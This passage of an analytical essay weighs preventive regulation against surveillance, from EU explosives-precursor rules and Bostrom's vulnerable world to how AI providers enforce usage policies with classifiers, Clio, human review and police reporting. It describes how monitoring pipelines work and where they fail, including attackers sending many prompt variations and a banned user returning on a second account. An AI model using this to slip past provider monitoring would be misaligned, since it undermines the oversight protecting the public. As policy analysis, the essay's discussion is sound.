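Sellers may not supply chemicals in the stricter group to the public above set concentrations. For example, anyone can buy hydrogen peroxide at up to 12%, and a member state may license private buyers to have it at up to 35%. Officials reviewing a licence application consider the applicant's need, criminal record and storage arrangements, and whether a weaker product would do. A licence lasts at most three years. The other group, which includes the fertiliser calcium nitrate, stays on open sale, and an ordinary purchase creates no record under the regulation.

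A business that wants a chemical from the stricter group must give the seller proof of identity, its trade, its name, address and registration number, and the intended use. The seller then judges whether that use fits the trade. A seller who has checked the same customer within the past year need not ask again unless the new order differs significantly from earlier ones. The European Union requires sellers to keep the information for 18 months and to show it to inspectors or the police on request.

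So far this is close to Mill's register, with a retention period added. But sellers of substances in either group must also report suspicious transactions, much as banks report suspicious payments. They must do so within 24 hours of judging a purchase or attempted purchase suspicious, and name the customer if they can. The warning signs include vagueness about the intended use, unusual quantities, refusal to show identification and insistence on paying with large amounts of cash. European sellers therefore have to judge the customer's answers, which Mill's shopkeeper only had to record, and they may report people who have committed no crime and are just shy or prefer cash.

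The seller observes the customer only during the sale, since he has no duty to find out what happens to the chemical afterwards. But the ban also covers private possession and use, which the seller cannot see. The authorities could find an illegal stock in a customer's garage only through a search, a tip or an accident, so the enforcement argument still applies to this part of the rule.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also change the concentration limits and add substances to the group that requires only reporting, but adding one to the stricter group requires new legislation. The Commission must base each change on an analysis showing that it is unlikely to burden sellers and consumers disproportionately. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block a change within two months, though an urgent one takes effect immediately.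 A member state may restrict a new chemical on its own, but the Commission can overrule it.

The EU has already tightened its rules. A 2013 regulation let member states allow the public to buy restricted chemicals through licences or registration. Registration was close to what Mill wanted. By 2019 EU legislators had decided that these controls did not adequately keep precursors away from criminals, and the new regulation lets member states use only licences. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2025)148* (2025), on its internal security strategy, set out plans for a further review to add high-risk chemicals.

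Controls on chemicals used to make illegal drugs are growing too. The EU's drugs agency, EUDA (2026), announced that the Commission had added nine chemicals to the controls. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026) reports that parliamentary committees backed a draft under which online marketplaces would have to verify that sellers are authorised before listing their goods.

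This history gives the objector a good argument. Mill's mild measure did not stop enough criminals, and its failure became a reason for a stricter one. Humboldt's test offers little protection against this, because a failed rule is the kind of past experience he wanted lawmakers to consult.

But the expansion has gone one chemical at a time, through published decisions that other institutions could block. A counter-terrorism agenda that the European Commission issued in February 2026 shows how much further the same reasoning could go. The Commission noted that terrorists had taken up drones and 3D-printed weapons as well as knives and vehicles, and concluded that access to the means of attack "needs to be further restricted". Applied to everything on that list, this would restrict access to kitchen knives and family cars. The Commission could not do that by adjusting the precursor lists,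 which cover only substances that could go into explosives. Legislators would have to pass a new law and defend it in public.

As with other registers, officials might search these records for unrelated purposes. Sellers keep them so that the authorities can check compliance and prevent or detect bomb-making, and EU data-protection law restricts the use of personal data for other purposes. But the regulation does not require the police to obtain a judge's order or identify a particular crime before inspecting the records, and a later law could add new purposes.

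Deletion is a firmer safeguard, because nobody can search a record that no longer exists. The seller's duty to keep the information ends after 18 months, and data-protection law discourages keeping it longer. The drawback is that a bomb may follow long after the purchase, as the EU itself acknowledges, and a bomb-maker who waits two years may leave no trace in the seller's files. The regulation sets no retention period for the suspicion reports that national authorities receive. A customer reported by mistake could therefore stay on file longer than one who buys a restricted acid.

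The EU's legislators stated that the duties of online marketplaces should not amount to general monitoring. Marketplaces must have reasonable procedures for detecting suspicious sales of the listed chemicals, but the regulation does not make them liable for sales that those procedures miss. They can comply without examining anyone's purchases of books or shoes, because they know in advance which products are listed.

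The provider of a hosted AI model cannot narrow its search in the same way. It sells one product for every purpose and can learn a customer's purpose, if at all, only from what the customer types.

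## Two views that accept the link between prevention and surveillance

The provider of a hosted model would have to examine what everyone types to stop every criminal. Supporters of limited rules, such as Mill, avoid this by accepting that some criminals will not be stopped. Two other views agree that reliable prevention would require pervasive monitoring, but draw opposite conclusions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), argues that a sufficiently dangerous invention would make such monitoring necessary. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), argue that keeping powerful AI away from bad actors would require ever harsher enforcement and still fail, so society should prepare to withstand misuse.

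### Easy nukes

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government could ban research in nuclear physics, but some of the students barred from the field would work out why, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. The government could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Bostrom expects that attackers would destroy many cities, and that enforcing the ban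 would take paid informants, frequent raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. He calls this the optimistic scenario, because in the pessimistic one law and order breaks down completely.

Bostrom generalises from this example to the vulnerable world hypothesis, which is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall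 of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Why a few people would be enough

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation whatever the consequences. He finds it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Their motives might include hatred, extortion, delusion or curiosity about what would happen.

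The number of such people needed to destroy civilisation depends on the weapon. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a germ in a year that killed billions after a single release, one success would be enough, and Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. He points out that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

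The threat of punishment, like the lawsuits that Shavell considered, does little to deter people who expect to die. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of such people might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a new weapon would require. Suppose there are 10,000 such people, and the number needed to devastate civilisation is between one and 10,000, with each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) equally likely. Cutting the group to 5,000 helps only if the weapon needs more than 5,000 attackers, which has a probability of about 7.5%.

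Bostrom considers watching everyone because, for the harms he has in mind, even a small failure rate is too high. If surveillance stopped 99.9% of 8,000 attackers, eight would still succeed. With easy nukes, they could destroy eight cities, and with the germ, any one of them could kill billions.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates what such watching might involve with a system he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around their neck. Programs interpret the video and sound in real time and forward anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of how a government could use the system.

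If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, he says, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP. He gives no breakdown of the $140, so it is better read as an illustration of how cheap surveillance might become than as a forecast. The figure also leaves out what people would lose. The system would record nearly everything everyone did, although programs would examine most of the recordings and officers would see only the parts the programs flagged.

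Another drawback is that innocent people would be imprisoned by mistake. Bostrom discusses locking up anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has a more than 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. He expects that, after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If there were 8,000 plotters, that would put 800,000 innocent people in prison.

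Bostrom sees weighty arguments for and against building the Panopticon and offers no overall judgement. He warns that despotic governments could use it to suppress rebellion, and that people who knew they were being recorded might become guarded and conventional. But he also thinks a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, too little time to build the system. A government could therefore build it in advance and leave most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it would be risky even if nobody intended to switch it on. One safeguard would be to require several independent bodies to consent before the system could operate.

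He would begin with narrower measures, such as tracking dangerous laboratory materials, running background checks on some laboratory staff and tightening know-your-customer rules for biotechnology suppliers. He warns that these would protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a time.

### Objections to universal monitoring

In the Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson questioned the claim, common in the technology world, that guns, germs and computer hacking were making it easier for small groups to do great damage. He had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend. He also worried that planning around very unlikely disasters would produce bad policy, much as lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law". The missing trend is a good reply to anyone who claims that the danger is already growing, but a weaker reply to Bostrom,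 who is concerned with a discovery that might come without warning. Still, a government that wanted everyone to wear a camera would need better evidence than the possibility of such a discovery.

The most serious objection is that the system would enable tyranny. Bostrom's argument supports suppressing only acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, such as mass murder. But the cameras would record everything else too, and a later government could change what the programs detect.

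The security expert Bruce Schneier's *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression* (2018), which is not a reply to Bostrom, explains what people could lose even under a government that only enforced the law. Gay relationships were illegal in many places before they were accepted, and Schneier argues that people needed privacy to form them and build a movement. He also thinks that with modern surveillance the United States could have enforced Prohibition so well that alcohol might still be banned. This is conjecture, and American states legalised marijuana in the 2010s, when surveillance was already extensive, although it did not include cameras worn around users' necks.

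Surveillance might also create more of the people it is meant to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. However, a novel is weak evidence about real terrorists. And if halving the residual would reduce the risk only slightly, doubling it would probably increase the risk only slightly.

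Ćirković also suggests that researchers map possible technologies in advance, so that governments can identify the black balls before anyone draws them. A good map might let a government watch a few laboratories rather than the whole population. But it could also show attackers which technologies to pursue, and Bostrom notes that research into risks can produce dangerous information.

### Defending the target

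Narayanan and Kapoor start from the difficulty of knowing what an AI user intends. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from someone who is phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords or other information). Access to more information about the user, such as their web searches, could help it do so. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose giving it such access, partly because an attacker could then steal the data.

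They also reject "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI. As training gets cheaper, they argue, more people can build capable models, and keeping the limits effective would need "increasingly draconian measures". They therefore agree with Bostrom about what strict prevention would require, but see it as a reason to rely mainly on other defences. Against phishing, these would include email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

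They call this approach resilience, meaning a system's capacity to deal with harm. Much of the work happens before an attack, but it mainly strengthens possible targets rather than restricting what people may do with AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan apply a form of the scope argument to AI in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They challenge supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop, for instance whether they would restrict open-weight models or require approval for every new release. They expect that without clear limits, demands for government power will keep growing as AI improves.

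Some of the history that Kapoor and Narayanan recount suggests that such demands can shrink. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. Court rulings and executive action also rolled back American restrictions on exporting encryption software. But Kapoor and Narayanan also note that terrorism with dynamite helped to expand FBI surveillance.

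They do not oppose every restriction. They regard export controls on AI chips as a modest measure and accept that limiting access to advanced models might help for a short time. But they doubt this could help for long, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, set out more fully how a society can reduce harm without changing which AI systems exist or who has them. They divide the possible measures into three kinds, which can be applied to a ransomware attack on a hospital:

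- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, for example through a credible threat of prosecution.
- Defence stops the use from causing the initial harm, as when the hospital finds and repairs its weak points before the crew breaks in.
- Remedy limits the damage after a break-in, for example with spare copies of patient records.

Bernardi and colleagues want these measures to complement restrictions on AI rather than replace them. They also support some monitoring of use, which could include requiring companies to publish aggregate statistics and having application providers log what AI agents do. But they think government oversight of ever-smaller developers would be difficult and undesirable.

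Resilience still involves some monitoring. To detect intruders, a hospital has to monitor its own network, including what its staff do there, but it does not need to know what anyone else has asked an AI model.

### A flaw that can be patched

Suppose an AI model can find a flaw in the patient-records software that many hospitals use. The ransomware crew could use the flaw to break in, but the software's maker could use the same model to find the flaw and then release a patch. The attack would then fail at every hospital that had installed the patch, whoever tried it and whatever model they used, without anyone having to read the crew's prompts.

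Kapoor and Narayanan think defenders can often gain the advantage in this way. For years, tools such as fuzzers, which test programs with large numbers of unusual inputs, have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, yet they became a core part of defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do.

The transition was difficult, however. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines in the early years of the internet, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. If 950 of 1,000 hospitals install the patch within a month, the crew still has 50 targets, probably including some of the hospitals least able to recover. A patch also cannot retrieve stolen records or bring back a patient who died while the computers were down.

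A temporary restriction could therefore help even with this kind of harm. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a company makes a new model available gradually so that society has time to adapt. If the first users include the people who maintain hospital software, they can repair flaws before the crew gets the model. Any monitoring of those early users could end once most hospitals have installed the patches. A stronger model may find flaws that the previous one missed, though, and the company would then have to repeat the process.

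### A pathogen that cannot be recalled

A released pathogen is a much harder case for resilience. A vaccine takes months to develop and distribute, and people can die before it reaches them. Bernardi and colleagues recognise that society may adapt too slowly when a risk could quickly do permanent damage. They note that society took decades to act on smoking even after people widely understood the harm.

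Kapoor and Narayanan propose stopping attackers after they use an AI model but before they release a bioweapon. According to *AI as Normal Technology*, information about bioweapons is already widely available online. An attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Their later essay therefore recommends better screening of synthetic biology orders and tracking access to dangerous materials. These checks could stop attackers whether they learned from a model, a textbook or a colleague.

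This is a good answer, but it still relies on monitoring to prevent harm. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA, like a European seller of explosives precursors, examines customers who have harmed nobody. The advantage is that the company sees only orders for one kind of product, whereas an AI provider that screened prompts would also see questions about users' health, work and families.

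Bostrom recommends very similar measures. He would rather have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order than let anyone buy a DNA-making machine. He differs from Kapoor and Narayanan mainly over whether such measures would be enough. In the easy nukes example, he assumes the ingredients are everywhere, so no supplier is worth checking. If someone could make a deadly pathogen with ordinary kitchen equipment, screening DNA orders would not stop them, and resilience would depend on vaccines, air filters and early detection of outbreaks. But watching everyone would add little to careful checks on suppliers if the work always required a scarce material that only a few companies sold.

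Practical skill is a less secure barrier than a scarce material, because a good enough AI model might teach it. The protection that skill provides therefore depends partly on how well models can guide a beginner through laboratory work.

Resilience also depends on governments doing things that many have neglected. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming, and blame this partly on the number of agencies and other bodies that have to cooperate. Methods for measuring resilience are also at an early stage. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes defining an outcome, such as resilience to a forecast shock, and the capacities thought to affect it, before designing a way to measure them. It would be risky to give up a restriction and rely instead on defences that nobody has yet built or tested.

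### Three questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is about values. Two people can agree on exactly how a monitoring system works and still differ over how much privacy they would give up to avoid a small risk of disaster. But much of it depends on three questions of fact, and the answers may differ between usage restrictions, know-your-customer rules and licensing:

1. **What does somebody have to observe for the measure to work?** Mill's register recorded only a sale, while Bostrom's Panopticon would record nearly everything people do.
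2. **Does the monitoring stay within those limits?** Schneier expects surveillance to encourage new prohibitions, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions on AI to escalate. Bostrom thinks that careful design might prevent abuse but leaves open how likely this is.
3. **Does the measure work without reaching further?** Bostrom doubts that partial measures are enough when one failure could kill billions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to get around restrictions on AI models, so that governments would have to keep extending the restrictions or give them up.

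## Usage restrictions: does enforcing them mean reading private conversations?

Enforcing a usage restriction requires examining what customers type. Programs do nearly all of this. How much people have to read depends on what the rules forbid and how many offenders the provider is willing to miss.

### What the rules forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) cover much more than violence. They prohibit academic dishonesty, spam, impersonation, political campaigning and lobbying, as well as automating high-stakes decisions about matters such as housing, insurance or policing without human review. Anthropic's policy also banned campaigning, lobbying and sexually explicit content when Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described its enforcement in *Clio* (2024).

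A provider can recognise some of these uses from the text alone. Detailed instructions for a bomb, for example, are dangerous whoever asks for them. Other uses depend on facts that the text might not show. An essay on *Hamlet* is cheating only if the student hands it in as her own. The hospital tester is allowed to map the network if the hospital has agreed, and a landlord can use a model to sort rental applications if an employee checks the rejections.

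Reading every word of these conversations would not show whether the user had broken the rule. The provider would have to ask for contracts, contact the student's teacher or visit the landlord's office. In practice it will probably take the user's word or leave the rule mostly unenforced. If the provider does insist on enforcing its rules, the enforcement argument is therefore strongest against those that depend on what happens outside the conversation.

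### From a refusal to a call to the police

The least intrusive method is to train the model to refuse. The model has to process a request to answer it, so a refusal requires no extra observation and creates no extra record. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company trains ChatGPT to refuse instructions or planning help that could meaningfully enable violence. It aims to allow neutral questions about violence, such as those for a history lesson, but leave operational details out of the answers. A refusal alone does not stop the user from rephrasing the request.

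Separate programs can also check requests as they arrive. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files. Software can also handle a flagged request without anyone reading it. For example, when Anthropic's safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model block a question about hacking, biology or chemistry, a less capable model can answer instead, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. The user might then get a worse answer.

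Looking for patterns across an account is more intrusive because the provider has to store what people write. Anthropic justified its June 2026 rule on 30-day storage partly with the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. The rule applied even to organisations that had previously arranged for the company to store nothing.

After a program flags a conversation, an employee may read it. OpenAI's reviewers look at the flagged conversation, the messages around it and the account's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation, and users can appeal against a ban. Under Anthropic's June rules, employees could not read stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers could open flagged ones. The system recorded each access in a log that the reviewers could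 not alter.

The last step is to tell the police, which OpenAI does when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI also discloses user data to governments that present valid legal process, or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). Information that a program examined for one purpose may therefore reach the state for another, if the company still has it.

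### A hundred attempts in a hundred million conversations

Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a model every day, and 100 of these are real attempts to prepare a serious attack. A classifier catches 99% of the attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations. A second filter, whose mistakes are independent of the first one's, keeps 90% of the real attempts it receives and 1% of the false alarms. These figures are invented to illustrate the proportions.

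| Stage | Real attempts | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| After the classifier | 99 | About 100,000 |
| After the second filter | About 89 | About 1,000 |

Although the classifier is very accurate, only about one flag in 1,000 is correct, because harmless conversations outnumber the attempts by a million to one. The second filter raises this to about one in 12. People then have to read about 1,100 conversations a day, or roughly one in 90,000. If each takes ten minutes, the provider needs 23 full-time reviewers, compared with about 2,100 without the second filter.

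Programs examine every conversation, and people read very few of them. But reading 1,000 harmless conversations a day still adds up to 365,000 a year, and the ones that look alarming may be unusually private. For example, someone who describes a violent fantasy to a chatbot may never have told anyone else.

The system also misses 11 attempts a day. The provider could catch ten of them by removing the second filter, but its staff would then read another 99,000 harmless conversations, or about 10,000 for each extra attempt caught. The remaining attempt is among the 99.9 million conversations that the classifier did not flag, and the only sure way to find it would be to read them all. Unlimited reading is therefore necessary only if no miss is acceptable. A provider can accept some misses when fraudsters use the AI to correct the spelling in their emails, but misses are much harder to accept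 when the danger is Bostrom's germ that could kill billions.

The calculation holds only if the two filters make different mistakes. If talk of exposed services and stolen passwords triggers the first filter, it may well trigger the second. If the second filter also flagged 20% of the first filter's false alarms instead of 1%, reviewers would have 20,000 harmless conversations to read each day.

It also depends on the forbidden use being rare. If one conversation in 100 instead broke a rule against cheating on homework, the same filters would send reviewers nearly 900,000 conversations a day. Providers are unlikely to hire enough people to read them all, so they would have to rely on refusals, punish users automatically or ignore most violations. A narrow list of prohibited uses therefore both protects freedom to ask and reduces the number of conversations that people have to read.

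### How often real systems get it wrong

Published rates suggest that 0.1% is plausible, though companies measure different things. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested programs that block help with dangerous weapons. On real traffic, the programs raised the model's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 380,000 more refusals a day at 100 million daily requests. A successor Anthropic described in 2026 had a refusal rate of 0.05%, or 50,000 refusals a day at the same volume.

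Forrester reports a much higher figure for Fable 5. Anthropic said the model's safeguards switch to the less capable model in under 5% of sessions. This figure includes correct decisions as well as mistakes, so it is not a false-alarm rate. It shows that a provider can tolerate frequent flags when the consequence is mild, whereas a system that required a person to read 5% of all sessions would be unworkable.

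Average error rates also don't show which users are wrongly flagged. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers often flagged harmless conversations about job applications, perhaps because CVs contain so much personal information. The classifiers also flagged security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. A security tester could trigger false alarms every week even if most other users never trigger one. If a provider counts flags against an account, her ordinary work could make her look like a repeat offender.

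### Whether a scan counts as monitoring

In 2005, when Americans were debating their government's interception of communications, the judge Richard Posner defended computer searches in the *Washington Post*. He argued that a computer's initial sifting of data does not invade privacy, because a computer is not sentient, and that it even protects privacy by keeping most of the data from intelligence officers.

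Posner is right about one kind of harm, the harm of another person learning something private. Suppose a man asks a model about his HIV medication. A program checks the question for signs of weapons-making, finds none and keeps no record of it. Nobody has learned that he has HIV, so he is much better off than if an employee had read the question.

But surveillance also gives the watcher power to act, even if no human reads the conversations. A program can refuse the man's question or suspend his account. The provider could also change the program's instructions, so that it looks for weapons today and for plans to attend a protest tomorrow, without collecting anything beyond what it already examines. Critics saw this danger in Bostrom's Panopticon, whose programs a later government could redirect.

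Cost used to protect against such changes. A government that wanted to read every letter had to hire people to open the envelopes. By contrast, Tamkin and colleagues estimated that their system could summarise and sort 100,000 conversations for $48.81. At that rate, processing 100 million conversations a day would cost about $49,000 a day, or less than $18 million a year, which a large AI company could easily afford.

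Using programs to scan everyone's conversations is still general monitoring, even if no person reads them. Limiting it requires rules about what the programs may look for, what happens after they flag a conversation, and who may change their instructions. The European Union's ban on general monitoring duties is one attempt to set such limits by law.

### Clio

Anthropic's Clio shows how much a company can learn about its users without reading their conversations. It uses AI models to find common patterns in a large sample of conversations. It writes a short summary of each one, such as "the user wants help debugging a website", then groups similar summaries, titles each group and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from broad topics such as writing to narrow ones such as dark comedy.

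Four steps protect privacy:

1. The model that summarises a conversation has instructions to leave out private information.
2. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
3. The model that describes each group also has instructions to leave out private information.
4. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals something private.

Tamkin and colleagues also treat details about a village of 100 people or a business of 15 as private, because a reader might identify them.

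To test accuracy, the team made up 19,476 conversations on known topics and used Clio to reconstruct the topics. Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The team also checked the results from 5,000 real conversations and found no group that contained private information. The company ran these tests itself and offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy.

Outside researchers Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz showed in *CLIOPATRA* (2026) that Clio's layers of protection can all fail at once and reveal a user's medical history. They used a local copy of Clio and invented medical conversations. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. In August 2026, a pilot gave outside researchers access to Clio. An audit for the pilot did not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues think the auditors assumed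 too weak an attacker.

Anthropic also uses Clio to enforce its rules, with some of the privacy protections removed. Safety staff can see small groups of conversations, including groups that contain private information, and can trace results to individual accounts. They need that link because the company cannot ban a spammer without knowing which account to close, whereas it can count how many people debug websites without knowing their names.

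In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam and removed them. Anthropic does not automatically ban people whom Clio has put in a suspicious group. A small number of authorised employees review the conversations first.

Clio's main weakness as a safety tool is that it looks for patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, and it cannot establish what a user intends. It could expose a spam network with hundreds of accounts and still miss one person planning a murder. Aggregate analysis therefore cannot replace examining individual conversations for the rarest and most serious harms.

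### Leaving the text with the customer

Companies that buy access to AI models have more privacy protection than individual users. Anthropic's September 2026 announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, describes a system that lets a business keep its prompts and answers in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's programs check a recent period of activity for serious misuse and send any flags to the customer, without requiring any Anthropic employee to read the conversations.

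Anthropic leaves the next step after an alert to the customer, whereas OpenAI may itself take action against the customer under a similar system it previewed a month earlier.

This works well if a bank employee misuses a model or a thief steals the bank's password, because the bank wants to stop both. But it works badly if the customer is the criminal, because a ransomware crew that registered a fake company would itself receive the warning about its activity. Anthropic limits the system to eligible customers, so the system depends partly on checking who those customers are.

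The arrangement also depends on bargaining power. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 business customers, including some of the largest American banks. Anthropic applies special rules to its most capable models, and individual subscribers cannot use a bank's storage for their chats. Individuals therefore get less protection from the provider's staff than banks do, even when their chats are more private, such as questions about a divorce.

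Still, the two designs weaken the claim that better detection requires people to read more conversations. They extend monitoring from single messages to activity over long periods and across several accounts, while reducing what the provider's employees can see.

### Questions that people stop asking

Reading people's conversations can change how they behave, even if the reader never acts on what she reads. The best-known evidence comes from Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016). Penney, a legal scholar, compared traffic to 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of American online surveillance. He chose the articles using keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media.

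Views of these articles fell sharply after the June 2013 leaks, and the longer trend changed from rising to falling. Reading an encyclopedia article about terrorism is lawful, and most readers were presumably students, journalists or people following the news. The study suggests that some of them stayed away because they feared being watched.

It cannot show this for any particular reader. Interest in terrorism could have fallen for other reasons, although these would hardly explain a sudden drop just after the leaks. The readers also feared a government, whereas a chatbot user may expect nothing worse from a company than a refusal.

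That difference shrank in 2025, when OpenAI said that it might report threats of serious violence to the police. The journalist Noor Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that people were furious, but their anger doesn't show that they stopped asking questions. A provider could check whether people did by repeating Penney's comparison with a tool like Clio, counting conversations about violence, drugs or mental illness before and after it changes its reporting rules.

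The effect may be stronger with chatbots, because their users often have accounts and explain why they want to know something, while Wikipedia readers need not log in and only choose an article. On the other hand, a chat feels private, and people may forget that a company can read it. Those who forget will keep asking without having really accepted the monitoring.

Monitoring also deters the wrong people. A man worried by his own violent thoughts may keep them from a model that would have urged him to get help, while a careful attacker can hide his purpose. A provider that counts only the attempts it catches will not notice the man who kept quiet, because he leaves no record.

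### Tumbler Ridge

A shooting in Canada led to a political dispute over what providers should do with alarming conversations. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed a teacher's aide and five pupils at a local school before killing herself.

OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025. According to CP24 (2026), the company's automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers. The reviewers considered telling the police, but the company concluded that there was no "credible and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar evaded the ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released her name.

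According to Seek Your Sounds, OpenAI said it set its reporting threshold to avoid over-enforcement, which can be distressing when, for example, police arrive at a user's home. After the attack, the company said it would have reported the account under its revised rules. Global News asked exactly when OpenAI had changed the rules and did not get an answer.

Under its published criteria, OpenAI can now find an imminent and credible risk even if a user has not stated the target, means and timing of an attack. The company also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for the failure to alert the police.

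The most serious allegation, still unproven, is that OpenAI's leaders vetoed its safety team's recommendation to tell the police. It comes from lawsuits described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI denies the suits' claim that Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, was involved in the decision. British Columbia has also sued, and Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports 37 other American lawsuits over the shooting.

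Reading more conversations would not obviously have helped with the first account, though people often use the case to argue for more monitoring. A program had already found the account and people had reviewed it, and the dispute is about what they should have done next. More monitoring might have helped with the second account, because the company needed some way to recognise that a banned user had returned.

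Reporting more people would also send police to more users who planned no violence. Suppose that reviewers see 1,000 similar accounts a year and one of the users will carry out an attack. Reporting all 1,000 might save several lives, but it would also send police to 999 people who were writing fiction, venting or asking for help. OpenAI knows which decision went terribly wrong, but the public does not know how many similar accounts led to nothing, so nobody outside the company can say whether a lower threshold for reporting is reasonable.

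The law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues for greater openness rather than wider reporting to the police. OpenAI has promised transparency about its reports to the police. Useful figures would include how many accounts reviewers consider, how many they report and how often the police find a real threat. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a national minimum threshold for reporting because he does not trust companies to choose their own. The two proposals are compatible, and a legislature would need such figures to set the threshold well.

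The rules could also apply to old conversations. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that OpenAI would review old flagged cases under its new standards and report any that met them. *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* notes that the company did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit. If OpenAI does conduct the review, people could face a police visit for messages it had already judged not to warrant one. Long retention therefore exposes users to later rules as well as those in force when they wrote.

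The lawsuits complicate Shavell's finding that liability requires less inspection than regulation, because a liability rule can increase monitoring when it makes one party pay for what another does. If a court can hold a provider liable for failing to report a user, the provider has a reason to monitor all its users beforehand. It also has a reason to report doubtful cases, since a murder victim's family is more likely to sue than a man the police visited unnecessarily.

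### When the restricted user is the state

The cases so far involve limits on private people, but companies may also try to limit what a government does with their models. In early 2026, the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on the mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

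Humboldt and Mill, who made the liberal objection to preventive rules, wanted to protect individuals from coercion by the state and society. A government department seeking to use a model for "all lawful purposes" could argue similarly that a supplier should not forbid a lawful act because of what might follow. But the department has no privacy of its own to protect, and it can use the model to examine the private lives of millions of people.

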